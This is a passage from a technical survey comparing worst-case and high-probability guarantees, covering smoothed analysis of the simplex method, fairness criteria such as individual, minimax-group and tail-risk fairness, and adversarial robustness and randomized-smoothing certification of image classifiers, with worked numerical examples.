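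Bach and colleagues offer a stronger reply by modeling noise that occurs in practice. They found that all major simplex solvers randomly perturb the problem, typically by about the error allowed in a constraint, often 10⁻⁶. Their model makes small random changes to the constraints' limits but not to the coefficients, so zero coefficients stay zero. They prove that the expected number of steps is polynomial if the problem is sensibly scaled, and they checked the scaling on standard collections of problems. The proof still assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, which Spielman concedes is not the most used. The solution may also slightly violate the original constraints, so this version relaxes the answer as well as the analysis, though by a fixed tolerance rather than a probability of failure.

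Adding noise inside an algorithm does not always help. In *From smoothed analysis to backward error*, Dereziński, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that solve n linear equations in n unknowns and can access the matrix only by multiplying it by vectors. They prove that if the noise does not depend on the matrix, solving the perturbed system accurately still takes a number of multiplications proportional to n in the worst case, whatever the noise distribution. In the Gaussian case, this is because a random Gaussian matrix is already hard for these algorithms, and adding independent Gaussian noise to it produces another random Gaussian matrix. A randomised algorithm that fits its perturbation to the matrix needs only about log n multiplications when the relative size of the perturbation is fixed.

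## Fairness for most people instead of all, from 2012

When the conditions in Z are people, a worst-case guarantee has a moral appeal that it lacks for parcels or linear programs, because every exception is a person treated unfairly. Two of the main definitions of fairness in machine learning are therefore worst-case requirements, one covering every pair of similar people and the other every group.

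### Similar treatment for every pair

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared at a conference in 2012, proposed individual fairness, the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their definition needs a metric d(x, x′), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If h(x) is the probability that a lender approves applicant x, the requirement is

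|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. The decisions have to be random, because with fixed yes-or-no answers, any two people less than 1 apart would need the same answer.

A lender can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. For a known list of people, this is a linear program with a constraint for each pair of people. With 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs.

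Statistical parity instead requires that groups receive loans at equal rates. A lender could achieve this by deliberately approving the least suitable members of a minority, perhaps to make the minority look like bad customers. Individual fairness rules this out if the metric d is a good one, but Dwork and colleagues show that it implies parity between two groups only if the groups are close in Wasserstein distance under d. For other cases, they give techniques that enforce parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible.

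Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the similarity metric. They call justifying the assumption that such a metric is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and it still is. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which concerns medical prognosis, notes that a young, obese person and an old, fit one may have a similar risk of stroke, so deciding who is similar requires human judgement about the context.

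### The best result for the worst-off group

Minimax group fairness needs no metric, but someone must name the groups. It minimises the largest risk of any group:

minimise over f: the maximum of R_k(f) over all groups k,

where R_k(f) is the mean loss of model f on group k.

Minimizing the worst group's loss differs from making the groups' losses equal. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 12% and 15% in two groups, and another has 16% in both. Under a rule requiring equal error rates, only the second is acceptable, although it is worse for both groups. Under the minimax objective, the first is better. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) reports real data sets on which minimax fairness is strongly preferable to equal outcomes for this kind of reason. Its algorithms reduce the problem to a series of ordinary training problems. They can also loosen the limit on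 the groups' errors to improve overall accuracy, but the looser limit still applies to every group.

Comparing models only by their highest group error rate can leave ties. Error rates of 12% and 15% tie with rates of 14% and 15%, although the first pair is better for one group and no worse for the other. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) adds a condition that rules out the second pair if the first is achievable. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a software toolkit, describes the aim as the highest overall accuracy among models that maximise the lowest group accuracy.

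Equal losses are sometimes the right target. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses the fact that a model with equal losses is minimax optimal if no other model improves every group, because a model with a lower maximum loss would have to be below the common loss in every group. However, a model with equal losses that meets this condition does not always exist, and the classifier with equal errors in the example above does not meet it.

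### Fair to almost every pair

The linear program of Dwork and colleagues guarantees fairness only for the people on its list. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, asked what a learner can guarantee for a whole population after seeing a sample. They allow a small slack γ and a failure level ε:

Pr[|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ] ≤ ε,

where x and x′ are independent random draws from the population. The learner must meet this condition with confidence 1 − β over its training data. Setting ε and γ to zero essentially restores the original requirement.

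A classifier that is exactly fair on a sample may not be exactly fair on the whole population, because it can discriminate against people whom the sample missed. A random sample of 500 people has a 61% chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population. A larger sample would probably include that subgroup but could miss a smaller one. The relaxed condition concerns a share of pairs, which a sample can estimate.

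Pairs that share a person are not independent, so Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into pairs that do not overlap. For a fixed classifier and a known metric, the arithmetic is then the same as for testing a controller. If 1,376 people form 688 pairs and none violates the condition, an auditor can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of all pairs do. When the learner also uses the sample to choose the classifier, the number of people required depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. This number grows with the inverse square of each of the tolerances on ε and γ, so halving both requires 16 times as many people.

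The relaxation also changes what a computer can do in a reasonable time. Rothblum and Yona describe people by n yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally common, and let the correct label be the first feature. They consider two metrics. Under the first, all people are at distance 1, so fairness imposes no restriction. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart with the opposite label at distance 0. An exactly fair classifier must treat the two alike, so its average error is 50%. If one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, the metrics can be built so that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart. A polynomial-time learner that must be exactly fair therefore has an error near 50% under both metrics, even though a perfect classifier would be fair under the first.

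A learner that only has to satisfy the relaxed condition can use the first feature. With 30 features, the chance that a random pair consists of counterparts is about one in a billion, so any practical failure level allows for these pairs. But every person's counterpart, who is identical under the second metric, then receives the opposite decision. The relaxation saves computation by ignoring exactly the comparisons that individual fairness was meant to protect. These metrics are contrived, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge, and exact fairness may be feasible for more natural ones.

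A similar problem can arise with ordinary metrics, because most random pairs are not similar. Suppose applicants fall into 100 equally common types, with distance 0 within a type and 1 between types. Only 1% of pairs belong to the same type, so a failure level of 1% permits any treatment. If half of each type were women, a lender could approve every man and no woman while violating the condition for only 0.5% of pairs. Rothblum and Yona prove that if ε = ε₁ × ε₂, at most a share ε₁ of people can suffer unfair treatment relative to more than a share ε₂ of the population. This guarantee is useful only if ε₂ is small compared with the share of people who are similar to a given person. A condition on all but a share ε of *similar* pairs would be more informative, though in this example an auditor would need about 100 times as many random pairs to test it.

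(Even the relaxed constraint is not convex. Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the mean amount by which |h(x) − h(x′)| exceeds d(x, x′) to εγ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ε of pairs can then exceed it by more than γ. This gives polynomial-time algorithms for linear predictors, and for logistic ones whose steepness has a fixed limit, at the price of excluding some acceptable predictors.)

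### A 4% minority inside a 5% failure level

Relaxations more often apply to individuals than to pairs. Suppose a company must choose between two speech recognisers, and a user's loss is the average number of wrong words per sentence. Recogniser A has a loss of 1 for 96% of users and 5 for the other 4%, who share an accent. Recogniser B has a loss of 2 for everyone.

A has the lower mean, at 1.16. Its 95% quantile is 1, compared with 2 for B, so a company that minimised the quantile would also choose A. The quantile excludes the worst 5% of users, which includes the whole minority. The company could truthfully say that A works well for 95% of users, even though all the failures would fall on one group.

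This pattern extends beyond the example. A small group contributes little to the training objective, so accepting worse results for it is often the easiest way to improve results for everyone else. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for low average loss combined with high loss for a minority. They list examples from speech recognition, face recognition and automatic video captioning.

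Lowering the failure level helps only gradually. If at most a share ε of the population exceeds a limit, up to a share ε/p of a group that makes up a share p of the population can exceed it. At ε = 1%, a quarter of the minority could still exceed the limit. To ensure that 95% of the minority stays within it, the company would have to set ε at 0.2%, which also imposes a much stricter standard on the majority.

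### Protecting groups without knowing who belongs to them

CVaR, the mean loss of the worst-off share, takes the minority's loss into account. A's CVaR is 4.2 at the 95% level and 5 at the 96% level, and B's is 2 at both, so B is preferable at either level.

CVaR also gives a guarantee for groups that nobody has specified. CVaR at the 96% level is the largest mean loss under any reweighting that gives no person more than 25 times their original weight. Averaging over a group that makes up at least 4% of the population is one such reweighting, so the group's mean loss can't exceed the CVaR. If all we know about a group is that it makes up 4% of the population, this is the smallest possible upper bound, because the group could be the worst-off 4%.

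Hashimoto and colleagues used a related form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). It limits the chi-squared divergence of each reweighting, which is the mean squared deviation from 1 of the ratio of new to original weights. They prove that a limit of (1/p − 1)² is enough to cover every group of size p or more, which gives 576 for p = 4%. A limit of 24 is also enough, because for these groups the ratio lies between 0 and 25 and has a mean of 1, so its mean square is at most 25 and its mean squared deviation is at most 24. The published limit is therefore much more cautious than necessary. It lets the adversary put all the weight on 0.17% of users, while a limit of 24 lets it put all the weight on 4%.

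They were mainly concerned about a feedback loop in which badly served users leave. Suppose one group prefers a setting of −1, another prefers 1, and each user's loss is the distance from their preferred setting. A setting of 0 serves both groups equally, but the mean loss is lowest at the median preference, which is −1 if the first group is even slightly larger. Users in the second group then have a loss of 2 and leave at a higher rate, so their group is even smaller when the company retrains.

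To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. They varied the mix of dialects and used either ordinary training or DRO. They then asked 1,000 paid workers to type held-out tweets and report whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for the majority dialect. The researchers simulated the changes in user numbers over time from these answers. The workers copied assigned tweets, so the results measure how well the systems handled a dialect, not how its speakers would respond.

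Two weaknesses limit the use of tail methods for fairness. The first is that the worst-off 4% may not resemble any real group. If a classifier makes errors on a random 10% of people, its CVaR at the 96% level for a 0–1 loss is 1, because the worst 4% of losses are all errors. The bound on a minority's error rate is then 100%, even if its actual rate is 10%. Averaging each user's loss over many sentences reduces this problem by removing much of the random variation. The second weakness is that the people a tail method protects may differ from groups with a history of discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their own method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where this can happen.

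The other weakness is that mislabelled data can look like a minority group. A method that gives more weight to high losses also gives more weight to these errors. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

CVaR is also awkward to train on. At the 99% level, a random batch of 64 examples has a 53% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, and so giving no information about how to reduce their losses. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, treat training as a game between a learner and a sampler that seeks the hardest examples. The sampler learns from the losses it observes and draws from a determinantal point process, a type of distribution over subsets that keeps the calculation manageable for large data sets. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for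 risk-averse optimization* (2025) explains that the variance of the gradient typically grows with the level, so algorithms that control it by enlarging their samples need significantly more computation.

### Tilted losses

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the mean loss with a smooth compromise between the mean and the maximum. For N losses L₁, …, L_N and a number t called the tilt, the objective is

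(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N].

As t approaches 0 this becomes the mean, and as t grows it approaches the maximum. In training, each example receives a weight proportional to e^(tL), so high losses count for more but every example keeps some weight. For recogniser A at t = 1, the average of the exponentials is 0.96 × e¹ + 0.04 × e⁵ = 8.55, and its logarithm is 2.15. Other tilts give the following values.

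| Tilt t | Tilted loss of A | Minority's share of the training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.39 | 99% |
| 10 | 4.68 | almost 100% |

B's tilted loss is 2 at every tilt, so the choice changes from A to B at a tilt of about 0.9. Unlike a failure level, a tilt does not directly represent a share of people, and it depends on the units of the loss. But because the exponential is convex, the tilted loss does give a guarantee for groups. The mean loss of a group making up a fraction p of people is at most the tilted loss plus log(1/p)/t, where t is the tilt. For the 4% minority under A at t = 2, this bound is 3.39 + 1.61 = 5.00, almost exactly the group's true loss.

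Li and colleagues tested fairness on data on credit-card customers, using principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data into fewer dimensions. Ordinary PCA can lose more information about one group than another. For each of two education groups, they measured how much worse the shared compression was than the best compression for that group alone, and then tilted these two losses. A tilt of 200 made the losses almost equal and reproduced an earlier minimax method, while a tilt of 10 narrowed the gap less. The experiment shows that the tilt gives fine control over the trade-off, but it used group labels and involved no decisions about the customers.

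Li and colleagues also tested the problem of outliers, using data with one rare example for every 20 common ones and 30% of the labels shuffled. A model trained the ordinary way classified 24% of the rare class correctly. They then used a positive tilt between classes, to protect the rare one, and a negative tilt within each class, to give less weight to examples that were probably mislabelled. Accuracy on the rare class rose to 78%, and overall accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. This only partly answers the question that Hashimoto and colleagues left open, because the method requires knowing which examples belong to which class.

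*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) studies how well tilted training generalizes to new data, a question Li and colleagues had left for future work. However, it focuses mainly on the ordinary mean loss over the population, and bounding that mean does not by itself protect a minority.

### Confidence in a fairness constraint

"High probability" has a different meaning in the work of Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

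Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − β,

where D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. The data are the only source of randomness. The probability is therefore a confidence, and the constraint itself does not have to exempt any share of people.

Their algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a promising model and the other for a safety test, which calculates an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model. The split avoids the same error as testing a controller on the plants an engineer used to choose it.

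Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithms by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between the mean errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% confidence. The researchers also predicted whether grades would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness, and only their algorithms reliably enforced all five.

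The strength of such a guarantee depends on g. The grade constraint limits an average, so a model could satisfy it while predicting a full point too high for half the women and a full point too low for the rest. If the constraint were that 95% of users have a loss of at most 1, recogniser A would meet it, and raising the confidence in the guarantee from 95% to 99.9% would not help the minority. A constraint that capped the minority's mean loss at 3 would reject A.

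### What protection costs in data

The most direct way to address the problem of the ignored 5% is to require the guarantee within each group. Suppose the company wants 99.9% confidence and accepts a recogniser only if no one in the test exceeds the limit. The formula for testing a fixed controller then gives the number of people it must test from each group.

| Guarantee | People to test |
|---|---|
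| 95% of all users | 135 |
| 95% of the minority, recruiting members directly | 135 |
| 95% of the minority, finding members by random sampling | about 3,375 |
| 99.8% of all users, which implies 95% of the minority | 3,451 |

Protecting the minority takes little testing if the company can find minority members, and about 25 times as much if it cannot. The test is also strict, since a recogniser that exceeds the limit for only 1% of the minority would fail it 74% of the time. A company that wanted to pass good recognisers more often would need a larger sample and a rule that allowed some failures.

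CVaR has a similar drawback. At the 96% level, a sample of 10,000 people provides only about 400 observations of the tail. If losses vary as much within the tail as in the whole population, estimating the tail mean as precisely as the overall mean takes roughly 25 times as many people.

Guarantees within groups require more data as the number of groups grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations. To be 99.9% confident about all of them at once, the company would need 270 people from each, or 276,480 in total, and some combinations may not have 270 members. If it tests only the ten characteristics separately, the 5% of women allowed as exceptions could all have the same disability. CVaR covers every combination above a chosen size without listing them, but the company must still choose that size, and smaller groups are left unprotected.

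## Measuring how often small perturbations cause errors, 2013 to 2020

Interest in small perturbations of a model's input grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image classifier can correctly classify a photograph but misclassify an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers usually limit either the largest change to any pixel or the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

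Adversarial training tries to make a model resist the worst of these changes:

minimise over f: the mean over examples (x, y) of [the maximum of ℓ(f(x + z), y) over all z in Z],

where x is an input, y is its correct label, Z is the set of allowed perturbations and ℓ is the loss of one prediction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made the standard version of the method popular. For each training image, an algorithm called projected gradient descent changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into Z if it has strayed outside, and repeats. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the altered image.

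### Lower accuracy on unaltered inputs

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10: adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network classified all its training images correctly, with or without an attack, so the loss appeared only on new images.

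Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a classifier robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy, however much data there is. In their example, the label is −1 or 1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many weak features equals a small multiple of the label plus standard normal noise. With 10,000 weak features and a multiple of 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

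A classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered examples can be wrong on only 1%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. When the strong feature is right, the adversary shifts the weak ones so that the example looks just like one with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature. The classifier therefore gets at least 80% of these altered examples wrong, which limits its accuracy under attack to 95% × 20%, or 19%. The other 5% of examples cannot raise this limit, because any success on them under attack requires errors on unaltered examples, which count toward the same 1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

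Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that images work like this. A change too small to see does not alter the correct label, so a perfect classifier would be both accurate and robust. They blame the conflict between accuracy and robustness on limited data. In their example, the correct function is a staircase, flat around each whole number, and nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where a straight line fits just as well. Ordinary training finds the line from a few examples. Adversarial training has to fit the flat steps around each example, and a staircase learned from few examples is often wrong where there were none. With enough data, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of training disappears, and adding unlabelled data mostly removes it too.

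Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, since the gap in accuracy shrank as they trained on more of the data. But Tsipras and colleagues observed the opposite, with adversarial training helping when examples were scarce and hurting when they were plentiful. The claim that more data would close the gap on CIFAR-10 was also an extrapolation. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), researchers were still trying to reconcile the two kinds of accuracy.

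Training on random perturbations can also reduce accuracy. In the staircase example, it caused a similar loss when data were scarce, because the model still had to learn the steps.

### A maximum that nobody can compute

Projected gradient descent can miss the worst perturbation. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any harmful perturbation exists is NP-hard for a common type of neural network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote that they knew of no exact method for checking this that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes.

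Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it. Several published defences had only made the loss hard for attack algorithms to follow, and stronger attacks later defeated them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) wrote that, of hundreds of papers on defences, they knew of only one, the 2017 paper on projected gradient descent, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

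### Classes that no proper rule can learn

A learning rule is called proper if it must return a model from the class it started with, as training does when it chooses the weights of a fixed network. In ordinary PAC learning, proper rules can learn any class with a finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this is not true for adversarially robust learning. They built a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper rule can learn robustly, even if the class contains a perfectly robust model.

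A small version of their construction has 300 inputs, far apart, whose correct label is always 1. The class contains one model for every possible choice of 100 weak inputs from the 300. Each model assigns the label 1 everywhere except at one point near each of its weak inputs. No two models are wrong at the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1 or below. An adversary who can move an input anywhere in its neighbourhood can fool a model only at its weak inputs.

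Suppose the data come from only 200 of the inputs, chosen at random. One model has all its weak inputs among the 100 that never occur, so it is perfectly robust. But a learner with 100 examples has seen at most 100 inputs, all with the label 1, and every model fits them equally well. The learner can pick a model with no weak inputs among those it has seen, but then all 100 weak inputs are among the unseen ones, at least half of which occur in the data. On average, the adversary succeeds on at least a quarter of the data. More examples would help with this class, but for any given sample size, a larger version of the class has the same problem, and Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into one class.

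A rule that labeled every input 1 would be perfect here, but it is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper rule can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension, though the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with that dimension. They designed their class to be difficult, so the theorem does not show that neural networks behave this way.

### Estimating the share of harmful perturbations

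Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring how common errors are instead of asking whether one exists. They give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly fail on some perturbed image, so a yes-or-no test would reject it without telling the manufacturer how likely a failure is. Their measure is

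Pr[s(z) ≥ 0], where z follows Q.

Here s(z) is the highest score the network gives any other class on the perturbed input, minus the score it gives the original class. The network changes its answer when s(z) reaches zero.

Plain random sampling works if this probability is not too small. In the control theory example, 688 draws without an error were enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the probability of error was at most 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is at most one in a billion takes 6.9 billion draws without an error. Estimating the probability takes even more draws, because a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 observed errors. If the probability is one in a billion, that means about 100 billion draws.

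Webb and colleagues instead adapted multilevel splitting, a method that Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published in 1951 to study the transmission of particles. It writes a very small probability as a product of larger ones, using a series of rising levels L₁, L₂, … that ends at zero:

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level before zero].

With a uniform distribution Q and the settings from their main experiment, the method works as follows:

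1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level so that 10% of the perturbations reach it.
3. Discard the others, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Try 1,000 small random moves on each copy, rejecting any that leaves the allowed set or takes s below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level reaches zero.

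Suppose that, at each of eight levels, 10% of the current set of perturbations reach the level, and that 40% of the final set reach zero. The estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or four in a billion. Computing it takes about 80 million evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need 250 million on average to find one error and 25 billion to find 100. If no error exists, the levels never reach zero, so the algorithm stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and returns an estimate of zero.

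Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that errors were possible in 172 of 500 cases and impossible in the rest. Splitting gave the right answer in all 500, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took three minutes for 10 billion draws and still missed the errors in 8 of the 172 cases. On a network with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

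The measure can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier as it trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of perturbations that caused errors also fell for perturbations of up to 0.2, but for those of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) defined a network as probabilistically robust if it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the distribution of its inputs. To check this, they first compute a region that contains every violation. They then use importance sampling, which draws more samples from that region and weights them to correct for the uneven sampling.

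Splitting does not provide the same kind of guarantee as plain sampling, because the copies are not independent and the random moves may fail to reach an isolated group of errors. Cohen and colleagues decided against it because it appeared to lack a formal high-probability guarantee. Webb and colleagues also warn that it may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, since the harmful perturbations may have a probability below the minimum, or even zero.

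### How random errors relate to the worst case

A model that rarely fails under random noise can still have an error very close to the original input. Ford and colleagues explain this using a flat decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes from right to wrong. When independent normal noise of standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value, only the component perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. That component is also normal with standard deviation σ, so if the boundary is at distance D, the error rate is Φ(−D/σ). An error rate of 1% means D = 2.33σ.

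The noise vector is much longer, because its length is about σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with σ = 0.1 the noise has a length of about 5.54, while the boundary is 0.23 away. An adversary who can choose the direction can reach the boundary with a perturbation less than a twentieth as long as the noise.

| Error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
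|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Lowering the error rate therefore adds little worst-case protection. The rate would have to fall to about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ to move the boundary as far away as the noise typically reaches.

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they found the noise level σ that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For most images, that distance was close to the predicted 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

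They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate under noise is 1%, at least half of the *noisy* images lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem does not limit how far the original image is from an error. For example, a model that failed only when the noise was longer than about 5.71 would also have an error rate of 1%, but its nearest error would be about 5.71 from the original image. Ford and colleagues found one real exception, an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits that resisted small perturbations better but did not improve under noise.

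They recommend testing claimed defences on noise because the test is easy to run. None of the failed defences they examined improved performance under noise either. But a model can resist small worst-case changes and still do badly under other conditions. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for the ordinary one.

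### Using noise to certify the worst case

Randomised smoothing uses errors under noise for a different purpose. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible guarantee for normal noise. The method takes any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often chooses when the input has random noise added to it. If f chooses the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

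R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ gives quantiles of the standard normal distribution. In practice Cohen and colleagues replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose there are two classes and an adversary moves the input by a distance r. Among all classifiers that choose the leading class with probability p_A under the noise around the original input, the one whose probability for that class falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. This boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input. After the move, this classifier chooses the leading class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is less than R. Any other classifier with the same p_A chooses that class with at least this probability, so the proof needs no assumption about f.

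The distance is the same as in the work of Ford and colleagues, where an f with a flat boundary and a 1% error rate under noise has an error 2.33σ away. A g built from any f with that error rate has no error closer than 2.33σ.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the leading class and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If f assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the leading class and σ is 0.25, the lower bound is 98.9% and the certified radius is 0.57. Even if f assigns all 100,000 to that class, the radius is only 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would require 24 million copies, all assigned to that class.

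Their results on ImageNet show what the certificates cost in accuracy.

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Images classified correctly with this radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by the full brightness range or a thousand pixels by 8/255 each. The radii are small, but in 2019 no other method could certify a classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs.

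A valid randomised smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the whole network, so the guarantee is still worst-case. The 0.1% is the chance that the random sample gave too large a radius for a particular image, not the share of perturbations allowed to cause errors.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may still be easy to fool. Nobody can compute g exactly, so a user must take a vote among f's predictions on noisy copies of the input and abstain when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, this procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and abstained on 12% of them. An attacker can cause more abstentions without leaving the certified radius by choosing a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie.

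### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The accuracies in the table are now out of date. Later systems remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before passing the image to a strong pre-trained classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. The diffusion model can misestimate the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this mismatch. On MNIST, an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

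The highest recent figures measure the size of a perturbation by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so their radii are not comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The method also approximates the network as linear near each input, so its figures are only as reliable as that approximation, whereas the original procedure makes no assumption about the network.

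Certification is still slow because each certificate takes thousands of evaluations. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the result in a single evaluation, calibrates the predictions with a conformal method, and reports almost the same certified accuracy. Conformal guarantees normally hold for a stated share of inputs from the same source as the calibration data, which is weaker than 99.9% confidence for each image.

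*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high, and that reducing it would take many more noisy copies. In the example with 99,000 votes out of 100,000, however, reducing the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% takes no extra copies and shrinks the radius by less than 1%. LipNeXt avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Its certificates are certain, and the method scales to networks with billions of parameters.

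## Training models to resist most perturbations, 2020 to 2022

Random sampling and multilevel splitting measure how often perturbations fool an already trained network. Training a network to resist most perturbations requires an objective between the mean loss over random perturbations and the largest loss over all of them. Researchers proposed three such objectives between 2020 and 2022. Each combines the losses ℓ(f(x + z), y) of a single image x over perturbations z drawn from a distribution Q, then averages the result over images.

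### Powers of the loss

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the Lq norm of the loss:

(E[ℓ(f(x + z), y)^q])^(1/q), where z follows Q and q ≥ 1.

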